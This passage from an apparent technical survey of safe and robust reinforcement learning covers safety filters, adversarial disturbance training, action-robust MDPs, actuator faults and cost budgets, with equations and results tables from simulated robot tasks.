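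The proof shows that the safety policy and the task policy both converge to the best ones in problems with finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact value calculations. It also assumes that some policy can keep the agent safe forever from at least one state. If the initial safety policy cannot do this, the algorithm improves it before evaluating the task policy. As the safety policy improves, the known invariant set and the list of permitted actions in each state grow. Inside the set, the task policy comes from an ordinary zero-sum game for reward, restricted to those actions. Outside it, the task policy is the same as the safety policy.

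In theory, a stepwise constraint needs no multiplier, because each state has its own set of permitted actions and the agent never has to trade risk in one part of an episode against risk in another. A cost budget does require that tradeoff, which is where the Lagrangian can lead to the wrong policy. DRAC uses a multiplier only because a neural network cannot check every action in a continuous range.

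Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Stepwise constraint | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole within 0.2 radians of upright | force on the cart, up to half the agent's |
| RacingCar | car stays between two boundaries | up to a quarter of the agent's range |
| Walker2D | torso within 0.25 radians of upright, at a height of 1.0 to 1.8 | forces on the torso and both feet |

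Every agent was tested under three conditions: no adversary, DRAC's safety adversary and DRAC's performance adversary. Only DRAC and SAC-RIS stayed safe in all three. SAC with an ordinary multiplier and RAC were safe without disturbances but not under attack. A version of RARL whose reward included a bonus for safe steps violated the constraints heavily even without disturbances, which supports the earlier argument that making reward robust does not protect a constraint.

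SAC-RIS trained without a performance adversary but stayed safe against one. The theory predicts this because a robust invariant set protects against every disturbance within the bound, whatever the adversary's goal. DRAC achieved considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, so training with the second adversary improved performance more than safety.

The results have two weaknesses. Every attack came from DRAC's own adversaries, which may not be the worst ones for the other agents. None of the outside methods combined an explicit constraint with an adversary, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the safety value from that of adversarial training.

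### Violations during training

An agent learns where the invariant set ends partly by leaving it. Li and colleagues report considerable violations during SAC-RIS's training and advise against training it on a real machine. During DRAC's training, the simulator did not end an episode after a violation, so that agents had to learn safety from h alone.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose guarantee also covers the learning phase. The method uses previously recorded transitions to build an uncertainty set that contains the true transition probabilities with high confidence. It then builds a shield, which restricts the agent's choices so that, for every model in the set, the probability of ever violating the constraint stays below a chosen limit.

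The shield works with a budget of probability. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and an action leads to one of two equally likely states. The agent may take the action if it can assign the states budgets that average 0.01, such as 0.02 and 0, and each budget covers the unavoidable risk from that state.

This requirement is weaker than h(x) ≥ 0 in every episode, but it holds from the first step of learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods cannot guarantee this. However, the shield needs data in advance and a finite model of everything that matters for safety. Such a model is hard to build for a robot with dozens of continuous state variables.

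### ISAACS and the fallback controller

SAC-RIS and DRAC teach one policy to be both useful and safe. ISAACS, which appeared a few months earlier, trains a fallback controller whose only purpose is to avoid failure, and any other policy can do the task. A safety filter between the two changes the task policy's action only when necessary to prevent a later violation.

The fallback controller trains in simulation against a disturbance policy that tries to cause failure. The two play a series of games, and both learn from a critic that estimates the safety value. Hsu and colleagues also rank saved versions of the policies on a leaderboard by playing them against one another, so a controller has to beat more than its latest opponent. *MAGICS* (2024) later proved that a variant of this training converges locally.

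The learned controller comes without a guarantee, so the filter treats it as an adviser whose plans need checking. Before the robot carries out an action from the task policy, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates that action, followed by the fallback controller, to obtain a reference path.
2. It calculates the region around the path that the robot could reach under any disturbance within the bound, given a controller that tracks the path.
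3. It enlarges this region by the size of the robot and checks it for collisions.

If the region is clear, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check. Every permitted action comes with a checked plan for what to do next, so the robot always has a safe option.

Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid. Against that disturbance, the filter had no violations, though it was moderately more cautious than the exact solution. Relying on the learned model directly, without the check, usually worked but led to some violations.

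The experiment is small, but the test is unusually strict because the adversary was the calculated worst case, not another neural network. The experiment also shows that a poor fallback controller makes the car more cautious, because fewer plans pass the check, but does not make it unsafe. The filter needs a model of the car that is accurate up to the disturbance bound, and enough computing power to calculate the reachable region while driving. Gameplay filters, a later variant for larger robots, replace that region with a simulated game against the learned adversary.

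### Capping the task value with the safety value

A task policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep choosing actions that would leave the safe region. The filter then intervenes repeatedly at the boundary, which makes movement jerky and reduces reward. The joint Bellman operator, which Rao and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids this by building safety into the value that the task policy maximizes.

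The joint value of an action is

Q(x, a, ā) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K h(x) } + γ min{ r + E[V(x′)], K Q_h(x, a, ā) }

where V(x′) is the value of the next state when the agent picks the best action and the adversary the worst reply. Q_h is the safety value of the current policy, and the constant K converts safety margins into the units of reward. The second minimum is the important part. An action's expected reward counts only up to K times its safety value, and if the safety value is negative, so is the cap.

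The table gives an example with three actions. It leaves out the discount factors and shows the smaller of the task value and K times the safety value.

| Action | Task value | Safety value | Joint value, K = 100 | Joint value, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 60 | −0.2 | −20 | −200 |
| Bold | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| Cautious | 40 | 0.3 | 30 | 40 |

The agent rejects the reckless action in both cases. With K = 100, it prefers the cautious action to the bold one, although both are safe and the bold one earns more. With K = 1,000, the cap no longer affects the safe actions, and the agent chooses the bold one.

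For finite problems, Rao and colleagues give a value of K that is always large enough:

K* = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and δ is the smallest margin that any safe policy keeps. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, K* is 10,100. δ is usually zero in continuous problems, where the safety value falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the invariant set. When δ is zero, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough, although under a further condition the loss of reward shrinks to zero as K grows.

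Learning is difficult because the two values depend on each other. The joint value determines the policy, the policy determines the safety value, and the safety value caps the joint value. A tiny change in the joint value can also switch the policy from one action to another. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value much faster than the joint value, so the cap always reflects the current policy.

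They prove that once the joint values are close enough to values that separate safe actions from unsafe ones, the remaining error shrinks exponentially. The resulting policy stays in the invariant set under every disturbance and, if K is at least K*, earns the highest reward that a safe policy can guarantee. The proof assumes that the safety value of unsafe actions is clearly negative. It also assumes that learning gets close to the right values, so it does not guarantee success from every starting point.

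An exact calculation on a double integrator with 60,379 discrete states and no disturbance shows how much K matters. The reward draws the object towards a point beyond the position limit. With K = 20,000, the joint policy matched the best safe policy. Its average loss was 0.54 with K = 10,000 and 5.6 with K = 1,000. A simpler method that uses the unconstrained task values and forbids unsafe actions lost 0.30. None of the policies violated the constraint, so the joint value is worth its complexity only when K is large.

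### Comparison with adversarially trained Lagrangian agents

The neural version, JointSAC, uses an adversary that pushes on the agent's torso. Rao and colleagues compared it with three methods for cost budgets, giving each an adversary that attacks its Lagrangian objective. The DRAC experiments lacked this comparison. They also compared JointSAC with a safety filter that switches to the safest action when the task policy's action looks unsafe.

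The 11 simulated tasks reward forward movement or balance. The agent must not fall in any of them, and in eight it must also stay below a speed limit. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the Lagrangian agents had a cost budget of zero. The table shows reward followed by cost for seven of the tasks, averaged over five training runs with 300 test episodes each.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
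|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| InvertedPendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
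| Hopper, speed limit (v1) | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,001 / 0.00 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0.00 |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on all 11 tasks and rounded to zero on seven. SAC with a multiplier reached zero on two tasks, and PPO with a multiplier on none. On five tasks, some other method earned more reward than JointSAC, but on four of these it also had a higher cost. The safety filter also had zero cost on seven tasks, so JointSAC's main advantage over it was reward. On every task except the pendulum, JointSAC's reward was between 8 percent higher than the filter's and more than three times as high.

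This is good evidence that an adversary alone does not make a Lagrangian agent safe at every step. However, the budget of zero puts those agents at a disadvantage. Since cost is never negative, the usual update can raise λ but never lower it, so an agent that violates the constraint early may be penalized too heavily for the rest of training. A small positive budget might have produced better agents, but it would not have guaranteed safety at every step.

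Some of the averages also combine training runs with very different results. The cost of 152.87 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 341 across five runs, which is what one run with about 760 unsafe steps per episode and four nearly perfect runs would produce. Likewise, JointSAC's cost of 0.03 on Hopper has a standard deviation of 0.08, so nearly all of that cost must have come from one run that averaged about 0.17 per episode. If a fall adds 1 to the cost and ends the episode, that agent fell in about one of every six episodes.

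Rao and colleagues also chose the settings based on the results. They used disturbances strong enough to challenge the agents but not so strong that every method failed. For each task, they picked the largest K that caused neither violations nor unstable training. These values were between 200 and 1,200.

### What survives neural approximation

The theorems for SAC-RIS, DRAC and the joint operator all require exact values for a finite set of states. A neural network only estimates these values, and an error of 0.05 can make a state with a true safety value of −0.03 look safe. Once the agent enters such a state, the proof that it can stay safe no longer applies. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks strict invariance, and the falls on Hopper are an example.

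In small problems, researchers can measure the error in a learned safety value by comparing it with a grid solution. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. The learned set covered nearly all of the true one. None of the 20 simulations started near its edge failed under the worst disturbance the researchers could calculate for the controller.

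Their quadruped, a simulated Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables, is too complex for a grid. An adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons at any point and in any direction, and a trial failed if the torso came too close to the ground. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 percent of 50 trials. A filter that switched to the fallback controller at the last moment raised this to 38 percent. In a third version, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials.

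The successful filter intervenes earlier. It picks the action closest to the one the task policy wants, subject to

min_ā Q_h(x, a, ā) ≥ β(V_h(x))

where β limits how much of the safety value the robot may lose in one step. If β(v) = 0.9v, for example, a robot with a safety value of 0.5 must keep at least 0.45 after the worst disturbance. The switching filter allows the value to fall all the way to zero before it reacts, and by then a small error in the network can mean that it is too late.

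With exact values, both filters would be safe, so the gap between 38 and 100 percent comes from how they handle approximation error. The filter's design can therefore matter as much as the training. But a filter with a failure rate of almost 6 percent could still succeed in 50 out of 50 trials. The formal guarantee is also much narrower than the original one. To save time, the filter uses a neural network to predict the worst ā instead of searching for it. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to that network's own, and a very different disturbance could be worse.

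ISAACS keeps the most of its guarantee because its runtime check does not rely on the network being right. Its proof does depend on the robot model and the disturbance bound.

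## What changes when the agent's own actions are corrupted?

When an agent's actions are corrupted, it loses some of the control it needs to stay safe. A worn brake has this effect, while a gust or a shove adds an outside force but leaves the motors working. Action-robust MDPs model the loss of control by letting an adversary take over part of the agent's action before it affects the environment.

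### Replacing an action or mixing it

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defined two problems in which an adversary corrupts the agent's actions. In both, the agent picks an action a, the adversary picks an action ā from the same range, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's share of control.

- In the probabilistic version (replacement), ā takes the place of a with probability α.
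- In the noisy version (mixing), the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā at every step.

Suppose a cart can brake or accelerate with a strength of up to 1, and α = 0.2. Under mixing, the worst case when the agent brakes fully is that the adversary accelerates fully, so the cart brakes at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Stopping from speed 1 then takes a distance of 1/(2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.5 without the adversary. An agent that always leaves this much distance at speed 1 can stop in time.

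Replacement gives the same average braking of 0.6 but no such limit. Over ten decisions of equal length, the adversary has a 3.3 percent chance of taking five or more, which makes net braking zero or negative. However far away the obstacle is, a long enough run of adversary actions will drive the cart into it, so the robust invariant set is empty. Replacement therefore suits a cost budget or a limit on the probability of a violation, but a constraint that must hold at every step needs mixing.

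The risk under replacement also depends on how often the agent decides. If the controller makes a hundred decisions in the same time instead of ten, the chance that half or more are replaced falls to about 2 in 100 billion, because each replacement is drawn independently and the fraction replaced tends to stay closer to α. A real brake fault doesn't become milder when the computer runs faster, so a value of α that is realistic for one control frequency can be far too lenient for another.

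### The Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward once the robot has actually carried out a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Under replacement, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_ā Q(s, ā)

The agent's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms, so the agent picks the action with the highest Q. Its caution comes from V(s′), which is low for any state where one bad action would be disastrous. This is why a robot on a cliff path keeps away from the edge. Tessler and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy is always enough here, and that it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits to a policy first.

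Under mixing, the two choices interact:

V(s) = max_π min_ā E_{a∼π}[ Q(s, (1 − α)a + αā) ]

When its own actions are corrupted, the agent may need to randomize. In an example from the paper, actions lie between −1 and 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.2, an agent that always plays 1 gets 0.6² = 0.36, because the adversary pushes the action towards zero. An agent that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability gets 0.64, because the adversary must act without knowing which was picked and can do no better than play 0.

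Replacement is a special case of a robust MDP. The adversary's policy ν shifts the transition model to (1 − α)P + αP^ν, where P^ν is the model that results from following ν, and it shifts the reward in the same way. The resulting uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. With α = 0.2, each model in it lies within an L1 distance of 0.4 of the nominal one, but the set leaves out any nearby model that no action could produce. The designer only has to choose α, which Tessler and colleagues present as a major advantage, though they acknowledge that the set can't represent every kind of disturbance.

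### Training, and what came later

For adversaries that replace the agent's actions, Tessler and colleagues proposed a method that repeats two steps. It finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the most harmful response to that policy. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, halving the error takes up to about 70 rounds at η = 1 and about 700 at η = 0.1, but smaller steps should tolerate estimation errors better.

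The neural version trains an agent, an adversary and one critic, which estimates the value of their joint behaviour. It builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. The researchers tuned it on the hopper. Replacement worked best there with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while mixing showed no clear pattern. They then used the same settings on other simulated bodies and tested the agents with changed masses and random actions.

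In most tasks, both versions beat plain DDPG, even without disturbances. The replacement version did worse than DDPG on the inverted pendulum, perhaps because an adversary with that much control makes balancing impossible. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent also lowered performance, although in theory the order of optimization should not matter under replacement. None of these experiments included a safety cost.

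*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much data an agent needs to learn a robust policy when its actions are sometimes replaced. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its algorithm comes within ε of the best robust policy after a number of episodes proportional to SAH³/ε², for small ε and ignoring logarithms. An ordinary MDP needs just as many, so robustness requires almost no extra data. The algorithm explores using optimistic and pessimistic value estimates, as RHC-UCRL later did, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best. The result applies only to tabular problems in which the agent maximizes reward without constraints.

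*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* finds the worst perturbation δ within the bound without an adversary network, by taking a few gradient steps on a second critic. This critic learns the policy's value under its worst perturbations. The agent then improves a weighted sum of its ordinary and worst-case values. If the gradients of these two values conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other.

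The table shows average return without an attack, then return under the strongest attack. The base algorithm is TD3, a successor to DDPG. For the 2019 methods, the researchers reported either replacement or mixing, whichever scored higher in each test.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | 2019 methods | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
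| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The 2019 methods lost most of their return on two tasks, and on the other two they resisted the attack about as well as agents trained with random noise. It therefore isn't clear that training with a learned action adversary is worthwhile. The worst-case critic did best throughout, but its lead over the 2019 methods on Walker2d and Hopper is within the margin of error, and the strongest attack uses the same kind of critic.

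### Adding a cost budget

The constrained version is an RCMDP whose uncertainty set comes from the adversary's policies:

max_π min_ν J_r(π, ν) subject to max_ν J_c(π, ν) ≤ d

Under replacement, the worst-case cost of a fixed policy follows from

V_c(s) = (1 − α) E_{a∼π}[Q_c(s, a)] + α max_ā Q_c(s, ā)

and the worst-case reward from the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. The most harmful ā for cost need not be the most harmful for reward, so the two-adversary problem from the drone example returns.

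Corrupted actions also set a minimum cost that no policy can avoid. Suppose the adversary takes control with probability α at each step, and every state has some action that costs 1. The adversary takes that action whenever it gets control, so the expected discounted cost is at least α/(1 − γ), which is 20 when α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. No policy can meet a smaller budget, so an ordinary Lagrange multiplier would keep rising indefinitely.

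The action-robust methods described so far do not solve this problem. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from their reward penalizes cost but does not enforce a budget. RHC-UCRL comes closer because its model of the dynamics can include mixing directly, but its fixed penalty can leave a small constraint violation. For stepwise constraints, SAC-RIS and DRAC already handle bounded changes to the agent's actions. Methods for general RCMDPs that need only worst-case values, such as RNPG, could use the equation above.

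Bossens's Adversarial RCPG enforces a budget, but its adversary changes transition probabilities directly, within limits that excluded the harshest grid test. In that test, half of all moves went in a harmful direction, and an action-robust set with α = 0.5 would have included it. Bossens suggests adding realism constraints to the uncertainty set in future work. One way to do this is to limit the adversary to what the actuators can do.

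*TCRL* (2026) uses a related cost critic for attacks on observations. It computes the highest cumulative cost over the actions that a corrupted observation could cause the agent to take, and constrains that worst case to stay within the cost limit. Replacing those actions with the ones an actuator fault could produce would give a critic for corrupted actions.

### How real actuators fail

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) names two hardware faults that most of the literature on legged robots focuses on. A joint can lock, for example because a gear breaks, or its motor can lose some or all of its power. If the motor loses all power, the joint swings freely under its load. Motors can also saturate, and commands can arrive late.

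If commands range from −1 to 1, algebra gives the smallest mixing weight α that lets the adversary imitate each fault at every step.

| Fault | What the motor delivers | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|
| Lost effectiveness | a fraction h of the command | (1 − h)/2 |
| Saturation | the command, cut off at ±m | (1 − m)/2 |
| Complete power loss | nothing | 0.5 |
| Delay | an earlier command | 1, if commands can reverse fully |
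| Locked joint | a fixed position under any load | none |

The weight of 0.2 in the braking example thus covers a brake at 60 percent of its strength. Covering one dead motor takes a weight of 0.5, which also lets the adversary cancel every motor at once. No legged robot could withstand that, so the designer must also limit how many motors the adversary can act on. Replacement fits lasting faults even less well, because it affects only a share α of the steps.

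Permanence also makes a fault easier to identify, because an agent with memory can work out from past steps which motor is weak. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses this in simulation. It multiplies each joint's command by a health value between 0 and 1, and trains a network to estimate these values from the last ten observations and actions. The policy receives the estimates as an extra input. The faults are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary.

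Cassie, a two-legged robot, had an average return on flat ground of 14.9 after ordinary training and 16.9 after training with faults. Adding the health estimates raised this to 52.1. In a cube-stacking task with a robot arm, the corresponding success rates were 12.2, 11.1 and 27.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing what was broken, which a policy without memory cannot learn.

A "disabled" joint in the legged-robot tests has a milder fault than the word suggests. The joint's health value multiplies its offset from a default pose, so at a health of zero the controller still drives the joint to its default angle at full strength. This is more like a joint locked in a convenient position than a motor without power.

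### An adversary that picks the moment

A permanent failure does more damage at some moments than at others. Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, gave the adversary a single decision, which is when to break the system. For an actuator failure, let G(s) be the best return that the agent can still get from state s with its remaining actuators. In essence, the value of the game satisfies

V(s) = min{ G(s), max_a ( r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ) }

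In each state, the adversary compares the damage from breaking the actuator now with the damage from waiting. Before the failure, the agent avoids states where G is low, and afterward it switches to the best policy for its remaining actuators. Mguni proved that the game has a single value and gave an algorithm that learns that value from simulation.

Suppose a drone earns 10 for crossing a lake and 8 for following the shore. If a motor fails, the drone earns 3 over land, where it can land safely, and −50 over the lake, where it sinks. If the drone crosses, the adversary waits until it is over the water to make a motor fail. The agent therefore follows the shore, where its lowest possible return is 3.

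But the game doesn't include the probability of failure, so the agent takes the shore route even if motors almost never fail. If failure is equally likely on both routes, crossing has the higher expected return whenever that probability is below about 3.6 percent. The game also accounts for safety only through the size of the loss, with no budget limiting how often the drone may sink.

If the failure rates are known, a planner can use them directly. De Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures*, model thruster failures as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each failure mode to every other. For each leg of a path, the planner checks in which failure modes the robot could still reach the next waypoint. It removes the probability of the other modes and looks for the path with the most probability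 left at the goal.

For example, suppose a path has three legs and all thrusters fail with probability 0.05 on each. If the robot can drift through only the last leg, the thrusters must work on the first two, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If the robot turns towards the goal early enough to drift through the last two legs, the probability rises to 0.95. The researchers' planner finds such paths, which move out from behind an obstacle early and then keep the robot's velocity pointed at the goal.

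### The robust action governor

Instead of training the agent to tolerate bad actions, an engineer can correct its actions with a model. The robust action governor, which Li, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, is a safety filter for systems with linear dynamics:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Ew

Here u is the command and w is a disturbance from a known bounded set. Before training, the governor's designer computes the safe set by working backwards from a list of the unsafe states. The designer repeatedly adds every state from which, for each permitted command, some disturbance leads to a state already on the list. The states never added form the safe set, which is the largest robust invariant set.

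At each step, the governor then considers the commands that would keep the next state in the safe set under every permitted disturbance, and chooses the one closest to the agent's command. If the model and the bounds are right and the robot starts in the safe set, such a command always exists, so the constraint holds during and after training. The learning update attributes the outcome to the action the agent proposed, so the correction is hidden from the agent, which remains free to explore.

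Li and colleagues applied the governor to a car that follows another. The following car can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, which can be up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. If the gap is closing at 5 m/s while the lead car brakes at its limit, full braking by the following car reduces the closing speed at 1.5 m/s², and the gap shrinks by 8.3 metres before it stops closing (ignoring the half-second between decisions).

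But the governor sits before the actuator, so an actuator fault can undo its correction. With brakes at 60 percent, the car can slow down at only 1.8 m/s², the closing speed falls at 0.3 m/s², and the same manoeuvre takes 41.7 metres. A governor built for healthy brakes would intervene far too late. The designer can treat the missing 1.2 m/s² as part of the disturbance, but the car then has to keep the longer distance even when its brakes are healthy.

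Adaptive filters are designed to avoid this permanent caution by learning the actuator's strength during operation. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, predict where a backup controller would take the system under the estimated model, and tighten the safety condition according to how wrong the estimate could be. They prove safety under uncertain actuation and limited commands. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) checks the command on a known reference model instead. An adaptive controller then makes the real system follow that model, with a safety margin for the tracking error.

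### Constraints under actuator faults

Recent control theory offers guarantees for particular faults. Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that a quadrotor with one dead rotor stays on its path if it starts there with a suitable orientation, and confirm this in simulation. The result depends on an accurate model.

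Learning studies cover more kinds of fault but usually measure something other than safety. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) reports better performance than two other controllers under lost effectiveness and under physical parameters the agent had not encountered. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) comes closer to testing unseen disturbances because it introduces actuator, dynamic and environmental faults only after training. A correction learned during operation helps the trained policy recover. Methods that did well on one kind of fault often did poorly on another, consistent with the observation in *FT-WBC* (2026) that training on predefined faults does not fully prepare a robot for others.

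The fault-recovery scores are returns, and Zhang and colleagues also report returns and success rates without a cost limit. A robot can achieve a return three times as high and still overload its healthy motors to compensate for the weak one, which a torque limit should prevent. A designer with a cost limit to meet would need the violation rate for each type and severity of fault, including faults not seen in training.

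The most direct evidence about constraints still comes from the SAC-RIS quadrotor, which stayed within its height limits while an adversary altered its motor thrusts. This result supports training against corrupted actions when the corruption is bounded and the test conditions resemble those in training, but it does not cover permanent rotor failure.

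## How strong should the training adversary be?

An adversary that is too weak never exposes the agent's mistakes, and one that is too strong leaves the agent with no acceptable way to do its task. Both failures can occur in the two-route example. Suppose the adversary raises the cost with a sidewind of strength w, where w = 1 is the wind in the earlier example. Route A then has a cost of 4w, route B has a cost of w, and the budget is 2.

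If training limits w to 0.5, route A has a cost of exactly 2, so the drone learns to take it in every episode. At full strength, the same wind puts route A over budget. As the limit rises from 0.5 to 2, the drone has to move a growing share of its flights to route B. When the limit is above 2, neither route meets the budget.

The outcome then depends on whether the drone may stay on the ground. If it has to fly and w can reach 3, even the best policy incurs a cost of 3. With a step size of 0.1, every update raises λ by at least 0.1, and after a thousand updates one unit of cost outweighs a hundred units of reward. The drone still flies, but reward hardly affects what it does. If it may stay on the ground, where it earns no reward and incurs no cost, some policy always meets the budget and λ can settle. But when w can reach 10, a policy that meets the budget can fly in at most one episode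 in five, even if the wind never gets that strong where the drone will be used.

An adversary can make a budget impossible to meet even when each disturbance is manageable on its own. Suppose a drone has to pass a tower on the left or the right, and the wind determines which side is safe. Passing on the safe side costs nothing, and passing on the other side costs 6. If the drone cannot sense the wind, its best strategy against the adversary is to toss a coin, for an expected cost of 3. The convergence proof of Bossens and Nitanda does not rule this case out, because its assumption allows a different safe policy for each transition model. But an RCMDP requires a single policy for all the models, so if the budget is below 3, the set of feasible policies, as Kitamura and colleagues define it, is empty.

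### What the limit measures

Designers limit disturbances in four main ways, each of which calls for different knowledge of the machine and its surroundings.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | the size of the disturbance w_t at each moment | the strongest gust or push on record, or a motor's rating |
| Total energy | the sum of ‖w_t‖² over an episode | how long gusts and impacts last, as well as their strength |
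| Probability of attack | the chance that the adversary controls a given step | logged rates of lost or corrupted commands |
| Distance between models | how far next-state probabilities can move from the nominal ones | prediction errors on recorded data |

A limit per step is the easiest to relate to hardware, but it lets the adversary push at full strength for the whole episode. An energy budget prevents that. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, a push of 50 newtons for a tenth of a second uses 5 × 50² = 12,500 units. The same budget allows a steady 5 newtons for ten seconds. It also allows 112 newtons in a single step, so an energy budget usually needs a limit per step as well. ("Energy" here is a term from signal processing and does not mean joules.)

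An attack probability suits intermittent faults, although the right value depends on how often the controller acts, as the cart with replaced actions showed.

When the adversary's strength is set by a distance between models, the choice of distance measure matters as much as the radius. Wang and colleagues list KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance as options. Suppose a simulator predicts exactly where a robot will be, and the real robot ends up one millimetre away. The two distributions do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible, and their KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only one millimetre, because it measures how far probability has to move. An engineer can therefore set a Wasserstein radius from measured tracking errors. The Hoeffding radius in Bossens's grid experiments came from the number of samples instead, so it reflected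 the amount of data rather than the disturbances the agent might face.

### Starting gently

Physical knowledge can fix how strong the adversary should be at the end of training, but an untrained agent may need an easier start. A curriculum raises the difficulty as the agent improves. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, kept the maximum force constant and changed how well the adversary aimed it. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), adds entropy bonuses to the game:

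max_π min_ν J_r(π, ν) + βH(π) − τH(ν)

H measures how random a policy is. At a high temperature τ, the adversary pushes almost at random, and as τ approaches zero it almost always picks the most harmful push.

QARL draws τ from a probability distribution and moves that distribution towards zero after each round of training. Each move must be small and must keep the agent's expected return at or above a chosen minimum, so the adversary improves only as fast as the agent can cope. For a constrained agent, each move could also be required to keep expected cost within the budget, though Reddi and colleagues did not test this.

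The experiments compared QARL with RARL and with two curricula that raise the force limit, on 15 simulated tasks with deliberately strong disturbances. The table shows the change in average return relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Method | Against a new adversary | With changed physics, no adversary |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force limit rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
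| Force limit rises with the agent's return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Starting with weak forces was no better than RARL overall, so this alone does not explain QARL's success. QARL may succeed because its agent meets large forces from the beginning, before the adversary has learned where to apply them. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot trained with QARL withstood wind up to four times as strong as in training, while RARL's agent failed. Reddi and colleagues say the other methods lost nominal performance, but the returns in the first column appear to come from tests against an adversary, so they do not measure the loss in undisturbed conditions. None of the tasks had a cost budget.

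### The dissipation inequality

A different approach limits how much harm the adversary may do for the force it uses. At the 2022 AAAI conference, Zhai, Luo and colleagues, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, took this idea from H∞ control, which also underlies some methods for walking robots. Their goal is to keep the gain, the size of the system's response relative to the size of the disturbance, below a constant g. A sufficient condition is that some function F of the state satisfies

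E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½ (g²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

F works like a store of energy. It can grow by at most what the disturbance supplies minus what leaves through the response r. In control theory, r would be an error that should stay small, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward signal as r.

Their algorithm, DICARL, measures by how much a step violates the inequality:

Δ = F(s′) − F(s) + ½ (‖r‖ − g²‖w‖)

The agent then maximizes its usual objective minus a multiple of Δ. The adversary maximizes the negative of the usual objective minus the same multiple of Δ, so it is penalized whenever it destabilizes the system. In each round, the agent and a network for F learn first, and then the adversary learns with F held fixed.

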